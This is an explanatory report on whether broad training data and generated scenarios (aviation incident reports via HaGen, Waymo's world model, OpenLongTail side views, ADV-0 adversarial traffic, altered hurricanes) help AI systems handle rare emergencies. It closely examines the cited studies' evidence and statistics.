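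Adding small trainable modules for different kinds of driving raised the rare-object score to 60.8% but lowered the ordinary driving score by another 3 points. This version responded to 84.7% of the rare scenes by slowing down. It did very well with living things and blocked roads, but worse than the original general model with solid obstacles that a car should steer around.

Larger general models did better even without fine-tuning for the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.0% on rare objects, while Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model with 10 billion parameters, scored 59.3%. Alpamayo scored 99.7% on living things but only 13.8% on other solid obstacles. Larger models were not always better, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 65.5% and the 32-billion version 59.0%. GPT-5.5 matched the recorded decision in only 40.0% of ordinary driving samples, so its score on rare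 objects does not show that it is ready to drive.

All of this concerns choices about single still images. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, asked models to plan the car's path in a thousand real recordings of uncommon situations, such as accidents, road closures and bad weather. On their scale, where higher is better, scores between 3 and 5 correspond to faults such as driving at the wrong speed.

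Two older planners trained only on driving scored 3.29 and 3.52. Three general models with no special driving training scored between 3.57 and 4.18. Alpamayo 2 scored highest, at 5.06. It is trained for driving and belongs to a family that started from a general vision-language model. Combining general and driving knowledge looks promising, though AutoVLA, another driving model that reasons in words, scored only 3.13.

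General models beat Alpamayo 1.5 at choosing an action such as "slow down", but Alpamayo 1.5 beat them at plotting a path in metres, with a score of 4.69. One likely reason is that choosing an action depends mostly on understanding the scene, while plotting a path takes training that general models lack. The two tests also used different general models, and at least two of the three in the second test were their developers' lighter versions.

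Wagner and colleagues found a more worrying problem for Broaden. The models wrote out their reasoning before planning a path, but the path departed from at least one action in that reasoning in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. A model might write that the lane ahead was closed and that it would slow down and steer left, then plan to go straight on at the same speed. When the two disagreed, the written actions were usually better. Even Alpamayo 2 planned every action it had written in only 14% of scenarios. General knowledge can evidently improve what a model writes about an emergency without much effect on what the car does.

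### Breadth, size and quantity

Most of these comparisons change several things at once.

| Comparison | Model size | Amount of training data | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues: speech | Different | Very different | Same |
| Ngo and colleagues: speech | Same | Same, at 113,000 hours | Same, with some overlap with the academic data |
| Zhang and colleagues: medical images | Different | Different | Same, but chosen by the specialist's scores |
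| Keng and Sun: jargon | Same | More for the specialist | Same |
| Alkaeed and colleagues: rewording | Same or similar | More for the specialists | Same |
| Bobe and colleagues: phishing | Same | More for the generalists | Different |
| Tang and colleagues: before and after fine-tuning | Same | More for the specialist | Same |
| Wagner and colleagues: rare road scenes | Different | Different | Same |

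The medical language models and the fine-tuned Qwen model had all learned from broad data before they specialised. Comparing them with general models can show whether specialising does harm, but it can't show how a model trained only on its own field would perform. The older driving planners are closer to that case, but they also differ from the newer models in design and age.

To find out whether breadth itself helps with emergencies, the engineer could train four models of the same design and size, each for the same number of steps. All four would get the same million flights, with the same five emergencies. The rest of the training would differ:

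- more passes through the same million flights
- additional routine flights
- the same amount of data from outside aviation
- outside data with every account of the emergency removed

She would have to choose the test emergencies before seeing any results, train each model several times, and measure separately whether it recognises the emergency and whether it responds well. If the model with outside data did no better than the one with additional routine flights, the larger amount of data would explain the gain. If it did better, but lost its advantage when accounts of the emergency were removed from the outside data, it had been relying on those accounts rather than on general knowledge of the world.

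She should also repeat the experiment with larger models. Radford and colleagues found that training on many languages and tasks made small models worse at English than training on English alone, but made large models better. A model small enough to run on board an aircraft might not have the capacity for the extra knowledge.

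## What aviation incident reports record and how they become scenarios

The outside data that might help the engineer includes written accounts of emergencies, which US aviation has been collecting for fifty years. One of the largest collections is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator. People submit reports when something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong.

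### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, after the crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, as NASA (2026) recounts in the fiftieth-anniversary issue of its safety newsletter. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

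The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised to waive some penalties for people who filed reports. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, many in aviation were uneasy about giving sensitive information to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, to run the system.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, if a pilot breaks a rule by accident and sends NASA a report within 10 days, the FAA may still find a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incidents that reveal a lack of competence, and it does not cover anyone with another violation on record from the previous five years.

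A pilot who strays into restricted airspace therefore has a selfish reason to report it candidly within 10 days. This incentive probably also skews the collection towards mistakes that the FAA might punish. The FAA acknowledges in its guide to the data that some people report to minimise their own culpability, though it thinks this is becoming less common.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and choose which reports to analyse fully. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved and destroy the originals. Fewer than 20% of reports reach the public database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA describes these as the most engaging and pertinent ones, so the people choosing them are looking for unusual cases, which the filters described earlier mostly discarded.

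A finished record contains a set of coded fields and the reporter's narrative, sometimes with notes from the phone call. The fields include weather, light, phase of flight, the component that failed, human factors and the outcome.

The system received 11,992 reports in June 2026, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 5,792 of them, flight attendants 2,022, private and other general aviation pilots 1,896, and air traffic controllers 432. It has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976.

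### What a count of reports leaves out

A single report is fairly good evidence that something can happen, but it is not proof, because NASA does not investigate the reports and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. Still, an analyst can learn from one report about a failure they had never considered.

Counting the reports is much less informative. The number of records of some kind of event depends on how often it happens, how often people report it, and how often analysts choose to enter it:

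records = events × chance of a report × chance of entry

To use made-up numbers, if pilots briefly strayed from their assigned altitude 10,000 times a year and reported 2% of these lapses, but had 250 engine fires and reported 80% of them, NASA would receive 200 reports of each, even though the lapses were 40 times as common. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, and they change as people learn about the system or become more worried about punishment. The FAA therefore advises against using the data to estimate distributions or trends.

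Some events hardly appear in the database. Nobody reports a danger that nobody noticed, and a crew that dies cannot file a report. ASRS also excludes accidents and crimes, and forwards reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. With thousands of near misses and almost no crashes, the database is a little like the hurricane training set without strong storms. The gap may matter less in aviation, because a near miss and a collision can differ by only a second or two. But a system trained on these reports to respond after an engine broke apart would have few examples from crews who failed to save the aircraft.

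### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on board died. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) puts much of the blame on a helicopter route that ran very close to the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet over the river's east bank would have been about 75 feet from a jet descending normally. The Black Hawk was above the route's maximum altitude, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

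After the crash, investigators went through the records of earlier close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport.

| Record | Period | Close encounters | Who had access before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines; others only in summary |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA and its data-sharing programme |
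| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA and its data-sharing programme |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 85 | FAA and its data-sharing programme |

The encounters in the last row are also counted in the row above. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably uneventful, since pilots could agree to keep clear of each other by sight, which the radar data does not record. But even the closest group averages about 26 encounters a year, compared with fewer than one a year in ASRS, so an estimate of their frequency based on ASRS would have been far too low.

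Although few, the ASRS reports described most of the elements of the accident in a public database years before it happened. One pilot reported changing course at about 400 feet to avoid a helicopter while landing on runway 33. A tower supervisor reported a helicopter at 800 feet where it should have been below 200. Others mentioned garbled radio calls, and controllers described how difficult it was to handle helicopters and aeroplanes at once, as the controller was doing on the night of the crash.

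The 90 controllers' reports were also easy to miss, because they made up about one in 1,900 of the 172,518 reports from the same airspace, all of which described something going wrong. A standard statistic was reassuring, but it did not cover events close to the ground, where the crash happened. Cockpit collision-avoidance systems, which do not issue urgent instructions that low, issued fewer of them per flight near this airport than the national average.

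The FAA's data-sharing programme used an AI model to sort the pilots' and controllers' reports, and its summary highlighted evasive manoeuvres on approaches to runway 33. Hindsight made this search much easier, because everyone already knew which airport, runway and kind of traffic to ask about. Other airports no doubt have reports that would look just as damning after a crash.

But hindsight is only part of the explanation. Controllers at the tower had already identified the collision site as a hotspot and proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but they met resistance within the FAA. An automated FAA system also flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period.

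Other organisations lacked data that they might have acted on. PSA Airlines reviewed its pilots' reports but could not see the radar-based measurements. The Army did not take part in the FAA's data-sharing programme, and its own system had no record of near misses in the area. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that 49% of helicopters on the route exceeded its altitude limits at least once, but the Army did not know this because it had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off alarms in other aircraft, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

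The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the crash. In March 2025 it removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts, and it later dropped the whole route. It finished a nationwide audit of helicopter charts in November 2025. The NTSB made 33 further recommendations to the FAA, including an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters, and a process for promptly telling everyone involved in one.

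Progress since then has been mixed. In September, the investigators judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, *NTSB*, AVweb, 2026). In November, a task group found remaining safety gaps around the airport, including an unresolved conflict over route altitudes (*Task Group*, AIN, 2026). The Army had planned to resume helicopter training flights there in December but agreed to wait (Shepardson, *Army agrees to delay resumption of Washington-area helicopter flights*, 2026).

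NASA can send alerts, and sent 35 in June 2026, but it has no authority to fix anything itself. Its August newsletter includes an account from a controller who watched a jet and a small aircraft converge near Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. Neither aircraft was on the controller's frequency, and the controller wrote that controllers "have been screaming about this for years."

### How HaGen writes a scenario

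An analyst who searches old reports has to know what to search for. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, present a tool called HaGen that is meant to suggest combinations nobody has thought to look for. It works as follows:

1. The researchers drew 10,000 ASRS reports at random and dropped those with no recorded outcome, which left 9,964. They set aside 1,993 of these for testing.
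2. The user chooses an outcome, such as "flight crew diverted", and can add conditions, such as clear skies on final approach.
3. A language model receives a prompt that lists the coded fields and the values allowed in each. One version of the prompt also includes three real reports with the same outcome.
4. The model writes a set of coded factors and a narrative that is supposed to match them.
5. Software checks the output's format, values and outcome, and finds the most similar reports among those set aside, so that the analyst can read about real events.
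6. The analyst decides whether the scenario deserves a place in the list of hazards.

The researchers tested three small language models, each with and without examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned each model on 1,000 reports, 100 for each of ten outcomes. The table shows the share of invalid outputs in 200 attempts, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Plain prompt: before / after | Three examples in the prompt: before / after |
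|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4% / 97% | 13% / 12% |
| Ministral | 47% / 98% | 23% / 81% |
| Phi-3.5 | 39% / 86% | 43% / 81% |

Llama, the best of the three models, performed far worse after fine-tuning when the prompt was plain, but about the same when the prompt included examples. The other two performed much worse with both kinds of prompt. The drop with plain prompts is surprising because the fine-tuning also used plain prompts. Given these prompts, the fine-tuned models usually wrote about a different outcome from the one requested. They may have learned to produce a typical report regardless of the request, though the experiment does not establish this. If so, they would resemble the driving model that got better at ordinary driving and worse at handling fallen trees.

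All three models date from 2024, and Mascia and colleagues expect that newer ones may do better, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The risk that fine-tuning removes an existing ability is less likely to have disappeared.

To measure realism, the researchers compared the coded factors in each scenario with those in every report they had set aside, and kept the closest match. They used the Jaccard distance, which for two sets of factors *A* and *B* is

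*d* = 1 − (number of factors in both) ÷ (number of factors in either)

Identical sets have a distance of 0, and sets with nothing in common have a distance of 1. Llama, given three examples but no fine-tuning, averaged 0.54. Two records with 13 factors each would be about that far apart if they shared eight.

The version of Llama with the lowest distance, 0.44, produced only 5 valid outputs out of 200, and the score covers only those 5. A user who chose by this realism score alone would have chosen one of the worst versions.

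On coded factors, HaGen was statistically no better or worse than older methods that do not use language models, and all of them beat random choice. Its advantage is that it also writes the story, which matters because the same factors can fit several very different events, depending on what caused what.

### Scoring a scenario by precedent

Since the older methods never produce an invalid set of factors, the researchers also built a combined version, HaGen+, in which the evolutionary algorithm EVA chooses the factors and the language model only writes the narrative. EVA starts with many candidate combinations, alters them repeatedly, and favours those with the highest plausibility score.

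The score measures how much of a combination has a precedent. Take a scenario with *p* possible causes and one outcome. For each size *k* from 1 to *p*, count the groups of *k* causes that have occurred with that outcome at least once in past reports, and call this number *δₖ*. Divide it by the number of groups of that size that could be made from the *p* causes, and add up the results:

*π* = *δ*₁/C(*p*,1) + *δ*₂/C(*p*,2) + … + *δₚ*/C(*p*,*p*)

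Here C(*p*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* causes from *p*. Mascia and colleagues give an example with two causes, *a* and *b*. Past reports contain the outcome with *a*, and with *a* and *b* together, but not with *b*. One of the two single causes has a precedent, and so does the only pair, so

*π* = 1/2 + 1/1 = 1.5

The arithmetic is right, but the case looks impossible because any report that contains both causes also contains *b*. So *b* must have a precedent too, and the score should be 2. With two causes, the definition seems to allow only scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The paper also presents a second formula as equal to the first, but that formula gives 2/3 in this example.

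The maximum score equals the number of causes, so scenarios with more causes can score higher. A scenario with two causes scores 2 if each cause and the pair have precedents. A scenario with five causes also scores 2 if every cause and every pair has a precedent, even if no three of the causes have ever occurred together. An analyst should therefore compare scores only between scenarios with the same number of causes, or divide each score by the number of causes first.

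A combination that occurred once counts as much toward the score as one that occurred a thousand times, so inaccurate frequencies in voluntary reports do not affect it. For the same reason, the score is not a probability, and a scenario with a high score may still be unlikely.

### What the scores reward

Both measures favour scenarios that resemble the past. A model that copied an old report word for word would produce valid output and would probably score well for realism if the test set contained a similar report, but the analyst would learn nothing new. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that a plausible scenario can score badly because nothing like it has happened yet, and suggest asking experts to rate the scenarios.

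EVA does require some novelty, since its combinations must be at a distance of more than 0.1 from past events. But changing one factor, such as daylight to night, could be enough. If two records have 13 factors each and differ in one, they share 12 of 14 distinct factors, so the distance between them is about 0.14.

This may still be useful, because HaGen is designed to find new arrangements of familiar things, and Koopman's construction worker with a stop sign was one. It cannot be expected to find a kind of failure that has never appeared in the reports, and its developers do not claim that it can. They use "novel" to mean a plausible combination that nobody has listed before.

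The Washington collision is the kind of rare event that this process can easily miss. ASRS excludes accidents. HaGen then omits the fields about a second aircraft, partly to keep the prompt short and partly because events with several aircraft are rare. The model could still mention a helicopter in its narrative, but it had no fields for coding information about one. Mascia and colleagues plan to add events with several aircraft later.

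The validity check also misses a good deal because it tests only a scenario's form, not whether its contents make sense. It would pass a generated scenario whose codes and narrative don't match, as happens in the paper's own example of an ASRS record. That record has codes for a failed flight control computer during a night-time climb in icing conditions, but its narrative is about a wing slat warning on approach.

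Links to real reports help an analyst check a scenario, but a similar report does not necessarily support it. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, found a related problem when they asked a very small language model to list the factors in 300 accident narratives, explain how they were connected, and support its answers with quotations. At best, 59% of the quotations appeared in the narrative, and the researchers stress that even a genuine quotation may not support the claim beside it. The model scored 32% for factors and 7% for the links between them, on a scale from 0 to 100% that penalises both misses and false alarms. A larger model reached 51% and 35% on a subset of 35 narratives. Mascia and colleagues would like a future plausibility score to reflect causes and not just coincidence, and these results suggest that extracting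 causes from narratives will be the hard part.

A fairer test of HaGen would copy the hurricane experiment. Researchers could remove every report of one kind of hazard, generate scenarios from the rest, and see whether the missing hazard turned up more often than in random combinations. They could also give the tool only old reports and compare its scenarios with later accidents. Those accidents would have to be more recent than the language model, which might otherwise have been trained on accounts of them. The Washington collision would qualify for Llama 3.1, provided the researchers put the second aircraft back, but one crash would not be enough to evaluate the tool.

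### From a scenario to a trained system

Mascia and colleagues did not train an operational system on HaGen's scenarios, so their results cannot show whether this training would make an aircraft safer. They intend the scenarios for safety analysts, who would review each one before using it. They say that formal acceptance would require trials in real certification programmes. Research on incident reports has mostly had similar aims. *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety* (Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies, most of them about sorting reports, finding common topics or extracting causes. ASRS was the most common source.

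Training flight software on a scenario would take a lot of extra work. "Icing, night, climb, navigation failure" does not specify how fast the ice builds up, which instruments fail first or what the aircraft weighs. Someone would have to choose those details and run them through a simulator to get the airspeeds and pitch angles that the software would receive in flight. One scenario could produce thousands of different flights, some physically impossible, and the incident report would be little help in telling which were realistic.

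## Whether generated scenarios improve driving in rare situations

Driving researchers have two main ways to generate the details that incident reports leave out. Some generate what a car's sensors would record during a rare event, such as a flood. Others generate the movements of other road users and search for the ones that make the car fail.

The 4,021 rare segments that Xu and colleagues chose from Waymo's driving logs provide a useful baseline. In each scored segment, people rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model's plan receives a path's rating if it stays close to that path and a lower score if it strays, with a minimum of 4. Training on the dataset raised one model's average from 7.14 to 7.22, and adding more cameras raised it by another 0.08. So about two thousand real examples helped only slightly, at least on a test that scores plans without the car carrying them out.

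### How Waymo generates a scene

Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. The company adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. It works roughly as follows:

1. Genie 3 learns how things look and move from an enormous and varied collection of videos.
2. Waymo trains the model further, so that it produces laser measurements as well as camera images, in the form that the sensors on its cars would.
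3. An engineer describes a scene in words, rearranges the road and traffic, or supplies a recording, which can come from an ordinary dashcam.
4. Waymo's driving software chooses an action, and the model generates what the sensors would record next. This repeats until the scene ends.

The car's actions change what happens next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that replaying recordings is not enough, since the recorded traffic does not respond to what the car does.

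Waymo has shown generated scenes of an elephant in the road and of a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The World Model learned to generate these scenes largely from general video, so it relies on Broaden as well as Simulate.

Waymo says this work prepares its cars for rare events, but the announcement includes no measurement of any safety gain. CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports Waymo's safety comparison between its fleet and human drivers. That result also depends on the sensors, the maps and the choice of roads, so it can't show how much the generated scenes contributed.

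Waymo's cars have since had trouble with some of the same hazards. In May, three months after the company showed the flooded cul-de-sac, it recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid flooded areas, according to DoNews' column on world models and roadworks, *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026). In June it recalled 3,871 after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones, a recall CBS News also covered in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. At the end of November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 after cars had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

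So a company's cars can mishandle a hazard that the company is able to generate. The recalls are weak evidence against generated training data, though, because Waymo has not said whether it trained its software on these hazards. DoNews also points out that similar failures can have different causes. One car may fail to detect that a road is closed, while another detects a danger but prioritises avoiding something else. Generated images seem more likely to help with the first problem than the second.

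### Real events with generated side views

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, did measure the effect of generated data on driving. They wanted to use the large amount of rare footage that comes from dashcams, which usually face forward. Alpamayo R1, the NVIDIA driving model that they trained, needs four views: the front, a close-up of the front, and one to each side. Their software creates the missing views in four steps:

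1. It estimates the car's path from the front video and smooths out the jitter.
2. It estimates how far away everything in the video is.
3. It calculates where the visible objects would appear to the other cameras. For cameras facing backwards it uses earlier frames, since something that was ahead a moment ago may now be behind.
4. A video model fills in the rest, one view at a time, using the finished views so that the new ones agree with them.

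The scenarios in this study are "synthetic" only in that software generated the side-camera views. The roadworks or animals in front of the car were real, and the close-up is a crop of the front view.

The researchers gave Alpamayo R1 different kinds of extra training and tested each version in the AlpaSim simulator, which turns real recordings into 3D scenes. AlpaSim draws new camera images as the car moves, so if the car drifts out of its lane, the images show the result. The table's last column shows the smallest numbers of collisions and runs that fit the published percentages.

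| Extra training | Collision rate | Driving score (higher is better) | Implied collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 0.534 | 10 of 17 |
| 10,000 randomly chosen clips | 11.1% | 0.716 | 2 of 18 |
| Random clips and NVIDIA rare clips, real side views | 0% | 0.764 | 0 of 18 |
| Random clips and NVIDIA rare clips, generated side views | 0% | 0.748 | 0 of 18 |
| As above plus Waymo rare clips, all with real side views | 5.6% | 0.736 | 1 of 18 |
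| As above plus Waymo rare clips, all with generated side views | 5.6% | 0.748 | 1 of 18 |

Most of the benefit came from randomly chosen driving, which removed 47.7 of the 58.8 percentage points, about four-fifths of the collisions, before the researchers added any clips selected for being rare.

It is surprising that 10,000 ordinary clips made such a difference. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), NVIDIA had already trained the model on 80,000 hours of driving. The extra clips probably taught it little about roads, and may instead have adapted it to the researchers' cameras and motion estimates. The original model is also a weak baseline in this simulator. KE:SAI trained a model in under a day, on one machine with eight graphics chips, that beat both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. That model has 68 million parameters, compared with Alpamayo R1's 10 billion.

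A bigger problem is that the reported collision rates don't match the stated number of test runs. Liu and colleagues describe 53 rare events with two runs each, or 106 in total, but no whole number of collisions out of 106 gives 58.8% or 11.1%. The percentages for each category fit 18 runs: eight at complex intersections, six with uncommon vehicles, two with cyclists and two in work zones. Weighting the categories in those proportions also reproduces the average driving scores. The original model seems to have had 17 runs.

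If there really were only 18 runs, the drop from 10 collisions to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop from 2 to none could easily be. If the rare clips had no effect, both collisions would still fall in the group without rare clips about one time in four. A car that collided in 15% of such runs on average would also have about a 5% chance of completing 18 without a collision.

The driving scores are slightly stronger evidence that the rare clips helped. At complex intersections, where both of the remaining collisions happened, the score rose from 0.659 to about 0.745 with either real or generated side views. But adding rare clips also increased the total amount of training data, and the study had no control like the one in the hurricane experiment, which here would be a model trained on the same number of additional ordinary clips.

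It is also hard to say how much the quality of the generated views mattered. They were much more consistent than those of rival methods. When software matched points between two views, 82% of the matches fit the camera geometry, compared with 19% for the next best method. But none of the models trained with blank side views for comparison. Alpamayo might have learned nearly everything it needed from the real front view, as the planner VAD did well on its usual score even without working cameras.

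Adding rare clips from Waymo's dataset did not improve the overall result. Scores rose slightly for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, but at complex intersections they fell from about 0.745 to 0.695, and one collision returned. The researchers attribute the drop to the Waymo clips showing the wrong kind of intersection. The NVIDIA clips included 671 examples of cones or closures overriding the normal lanes and 62 of a worker or police officer directing traffic, compared with 52 and none in the Waymo clips. One collision is too few to support a conclusion, but the lower score appeared with both real and generated side views, and the explanation fits the hurricane results, where storms helped only if they were of the right type.

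### Training against traffic that makes the driver fail

Many dangerous events involve ordinary-looking cars that behave badly. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a method that generates such behaviour. One model learns to drive, while a second, the attacker, controls a nearby road user and learns to make the driving model perform poorly. The attacker is not a copy of the driving model, as it would be in self-play.

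1. A simulator loads a traffic scene from a real recording, and a model of normal traffic proposes several paths that another road user might take.
2. Software estimates how well the current driver would do against each path by comparing it with the driver's own recent paths. This is much cheaper than simulating every combination, and it picks the more harmful of two paths about 80% of the time.
3. The software chooses one path at random, favouring those that would hurt the driver most.
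4. The driver practises against that path and learns from the result.
5. The attacker learns to produce more of the harmful paths, but a penalty keeps it close to normal traffic.

The two models take turns, so the attacks change as the driver improves. If *J*ₖ is the score the driver should expect against path *k*, the probability of choosing that path is

*P*(*k*) = exp(−*J*ₖ/*τ*) ÷ [exp(−*J*₁/*τ*) + exp(−*J*₂/*τ*) + …]

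The number *τ* controls how strongly the software favors paths on which the driver would score badly. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the driver would score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 against three paths. If *τ* is 0.1, the software chooses them with probabilities of about 3.5%, 26% and 70.5%. If *τ* is 5, the probabilities are almost equal, and if *τ* is close to zero, the software nearly always chooses the path with the lowest score. A moderate value worked best in the experiments. The researchers think that constant worst cases were too hard for the driver before it had learned much.

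The researchers trained driving systems with six learning algorithms and compared ADV-0 with three alternatives: replaying recorded traffic, attacks generated by hand-written rules, and an earlier method called CAT. They then tested every system on recorded traffic and on four kinds of attack.

| Training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Average crashes over all five tests | Near misses in real high-risk scenes |
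|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 32.0% | 89.5% |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1% | 28.7% | 74.5% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 27.9% | 83.0% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 24.0% | 63.5% |

ADV-0 drivers also did well against attacks they had not trained on. Against CAT's attacks, they crashed 27.1% of the time, compared with 31.3% for drivers that had trained on those attacks. The hand-written attacks were harsher, making a test driver crash in 69.6% of scenes, compared with 40.7% for ADV-0's, but drivers that trained on the hand-written attacks turned out worse.

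The last column is the most important because its events come from real traffic. The researchers searched held-out recordings for dangerous moments, such as two road users who would have collided within 0.4 seconds if neither had changed course. ADV-0 drivers had fewer near misses than the others. At their closest approach, they were on average 0.99 seconds from a collision, compared with 0.59 seconds for drivers trained on recorded traffic. This is good evidence that practice with generated behaviour can help drivers handle real dangerous behaviour.

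This evidence has limits. The high-risk scenes came from recordings, but the drivers still met them in a simulator and did not have to interpret camera images. The count of near misses excludes crashes. A driver that crashes in 16% of recorded scenes is also far from ready for the road, and improving it may be much easier than improving one that already drives well. But ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two planners of a different type, from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART.

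The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee for real traffic:

real score ≥ score against the attacker − [√2 *γV*/(1 − *γ*)] × √*D*

Here *V* is the highest score the driver can expect from any situation, *γ* is a number just below 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards, and *D* measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from normal traffic. With a typical *γ* of 0.99, the term in square brackets is about 140 times *V*. If *D* is above about 0.00005, the formula subtracts more than the best possible score, so its guarantee is useless. An attacker that had learned much would probably exceed that limit, so the experiments are a far better reason than the formula to take ADV-0 seriously.

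### Whether generators understand rare physics

ADV-0 generates only paths, so it requires little physics beyond how vehicles move. A model that generates images of a flood must also predict what deep water does to a car. Such a model probably learned least about the events that engineers most want it to generate, because those events are rare in video too.

*TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found this problem with everyday tools. The study asked image and video models, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, to show 80 tasks. Each task had a version with the usual tool, versions with unusual tools that would work, such as a coin for tightening a screw, and versions with tools that could not work. The models did worse with the unusual tools and worse still with the ones that could not work. The images still tended to look good, but the objects behaved wrongly. Even when the prompt described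 the correct outcome, the models often showed a more familiar one.

Errors also accumulate when a model generates each moment from the one before. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, list drift and invented content among the known weaknesses of driving world models, and warn that better-looking scenes do not necessarily make driving safer. A generated scene of a car driving easily through a metre of water could look convincing, but software trained on it would learn something false, as GraphCast did from false rainfall totals.

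This objection has reasonable replies. *TAILOR* did not test driving, and Waymo gives its model extra training on driving data. Engineers can also start from real footage, which Waymo says gives the most realistic results. The physics does not always have to be right, either. A car should stop before a flooded underpass however the water would splash, so a simulated flood with inaccurate physics might still teach it to recognise a real one. The objection is much stronger when the car is practising how to recover control, because a car that learns to steer out of an unrealistic skid may make a real one worse.

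### Altering real hurricanes

Weather researchers Hakim and Agrawal (2026) stay closer to the physics in *Gray Swan Factory* by starting with the recorded state of the atmosphere and looking for small changes that would have turned an ordinary hurricane into an extreme one. Their main example is Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic to Canada in September 2022. They wanted a version that turned west and hit the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

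They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections. Their software runs a two-day forecast and calculates

*L* = (*z* − *g*)² + *a* × (change to the starting temperatures) + *b* × (change in the first hour)

The first term measures how far the forecast is from a powerful storm at the chosen place, where *z* is the height of a pressure surface there and *g* is a very low target. The second keeps the starting conditions close to the recorded ones. The third discourages artificial noise, which the model would smooth away almost at once. The second and third terms are averages of squared differences, weighted by *a* and *b*. The software then works backwards through the forecast to find how each starting value affects *L*, adjusts the values slightly and runs the forecast again. It repeats this 1,000 times.

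In the altered forecast, Fiona turned towards the coast and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for the real Sandy. Two finer-resolution versions of NeuralGCM, with separately trained corrections, gave 927 and 929 hPa from the same altered start. Four other hurricanes also became stronger than Sandy. When the researchers instead made 1,000 random changes of similar size to Fiona's starting conditions, none produced a storm close to the altered one, so a developer who only generated many random forecasts would probably have missed it.

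The method does not show how likely such a storm is. The air in an important part of the altered forecast reached −22°C, colder than the record low of −21°C for that date and hour at a weather station in Virginia, which suggests the storm is near the limit of what can happen. The result depends on how strongly the researchers penalised changes. A penalty five times as large gave a storm of about 940 hPa, and no penalty gave 896 hPa.

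A more serious weakness is that the model's grid is too coarse to show a hurricane's core. The unaltered forecast started Fiona with a pressure of about 987 hPa, when the real storm was at around 930 to 935 hPa. An AI model trained on these storms might learn realistic paths but the wrong inner structure. Hakim and Agrawal propose using altered storms as training data but have not tried it.

A good trial would add storms generated by NeuralGCM to the training data from which Sun and colleagues removed every strong hurricane, and test whether FourCastNet could then forecast real Category 5 storms. The researchers would also have to keep strong hurricanes out of NeuralGCM's training data, because otherwise its learned corrections could pass information about them to FourCastNet.

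### How generated data can lose variety

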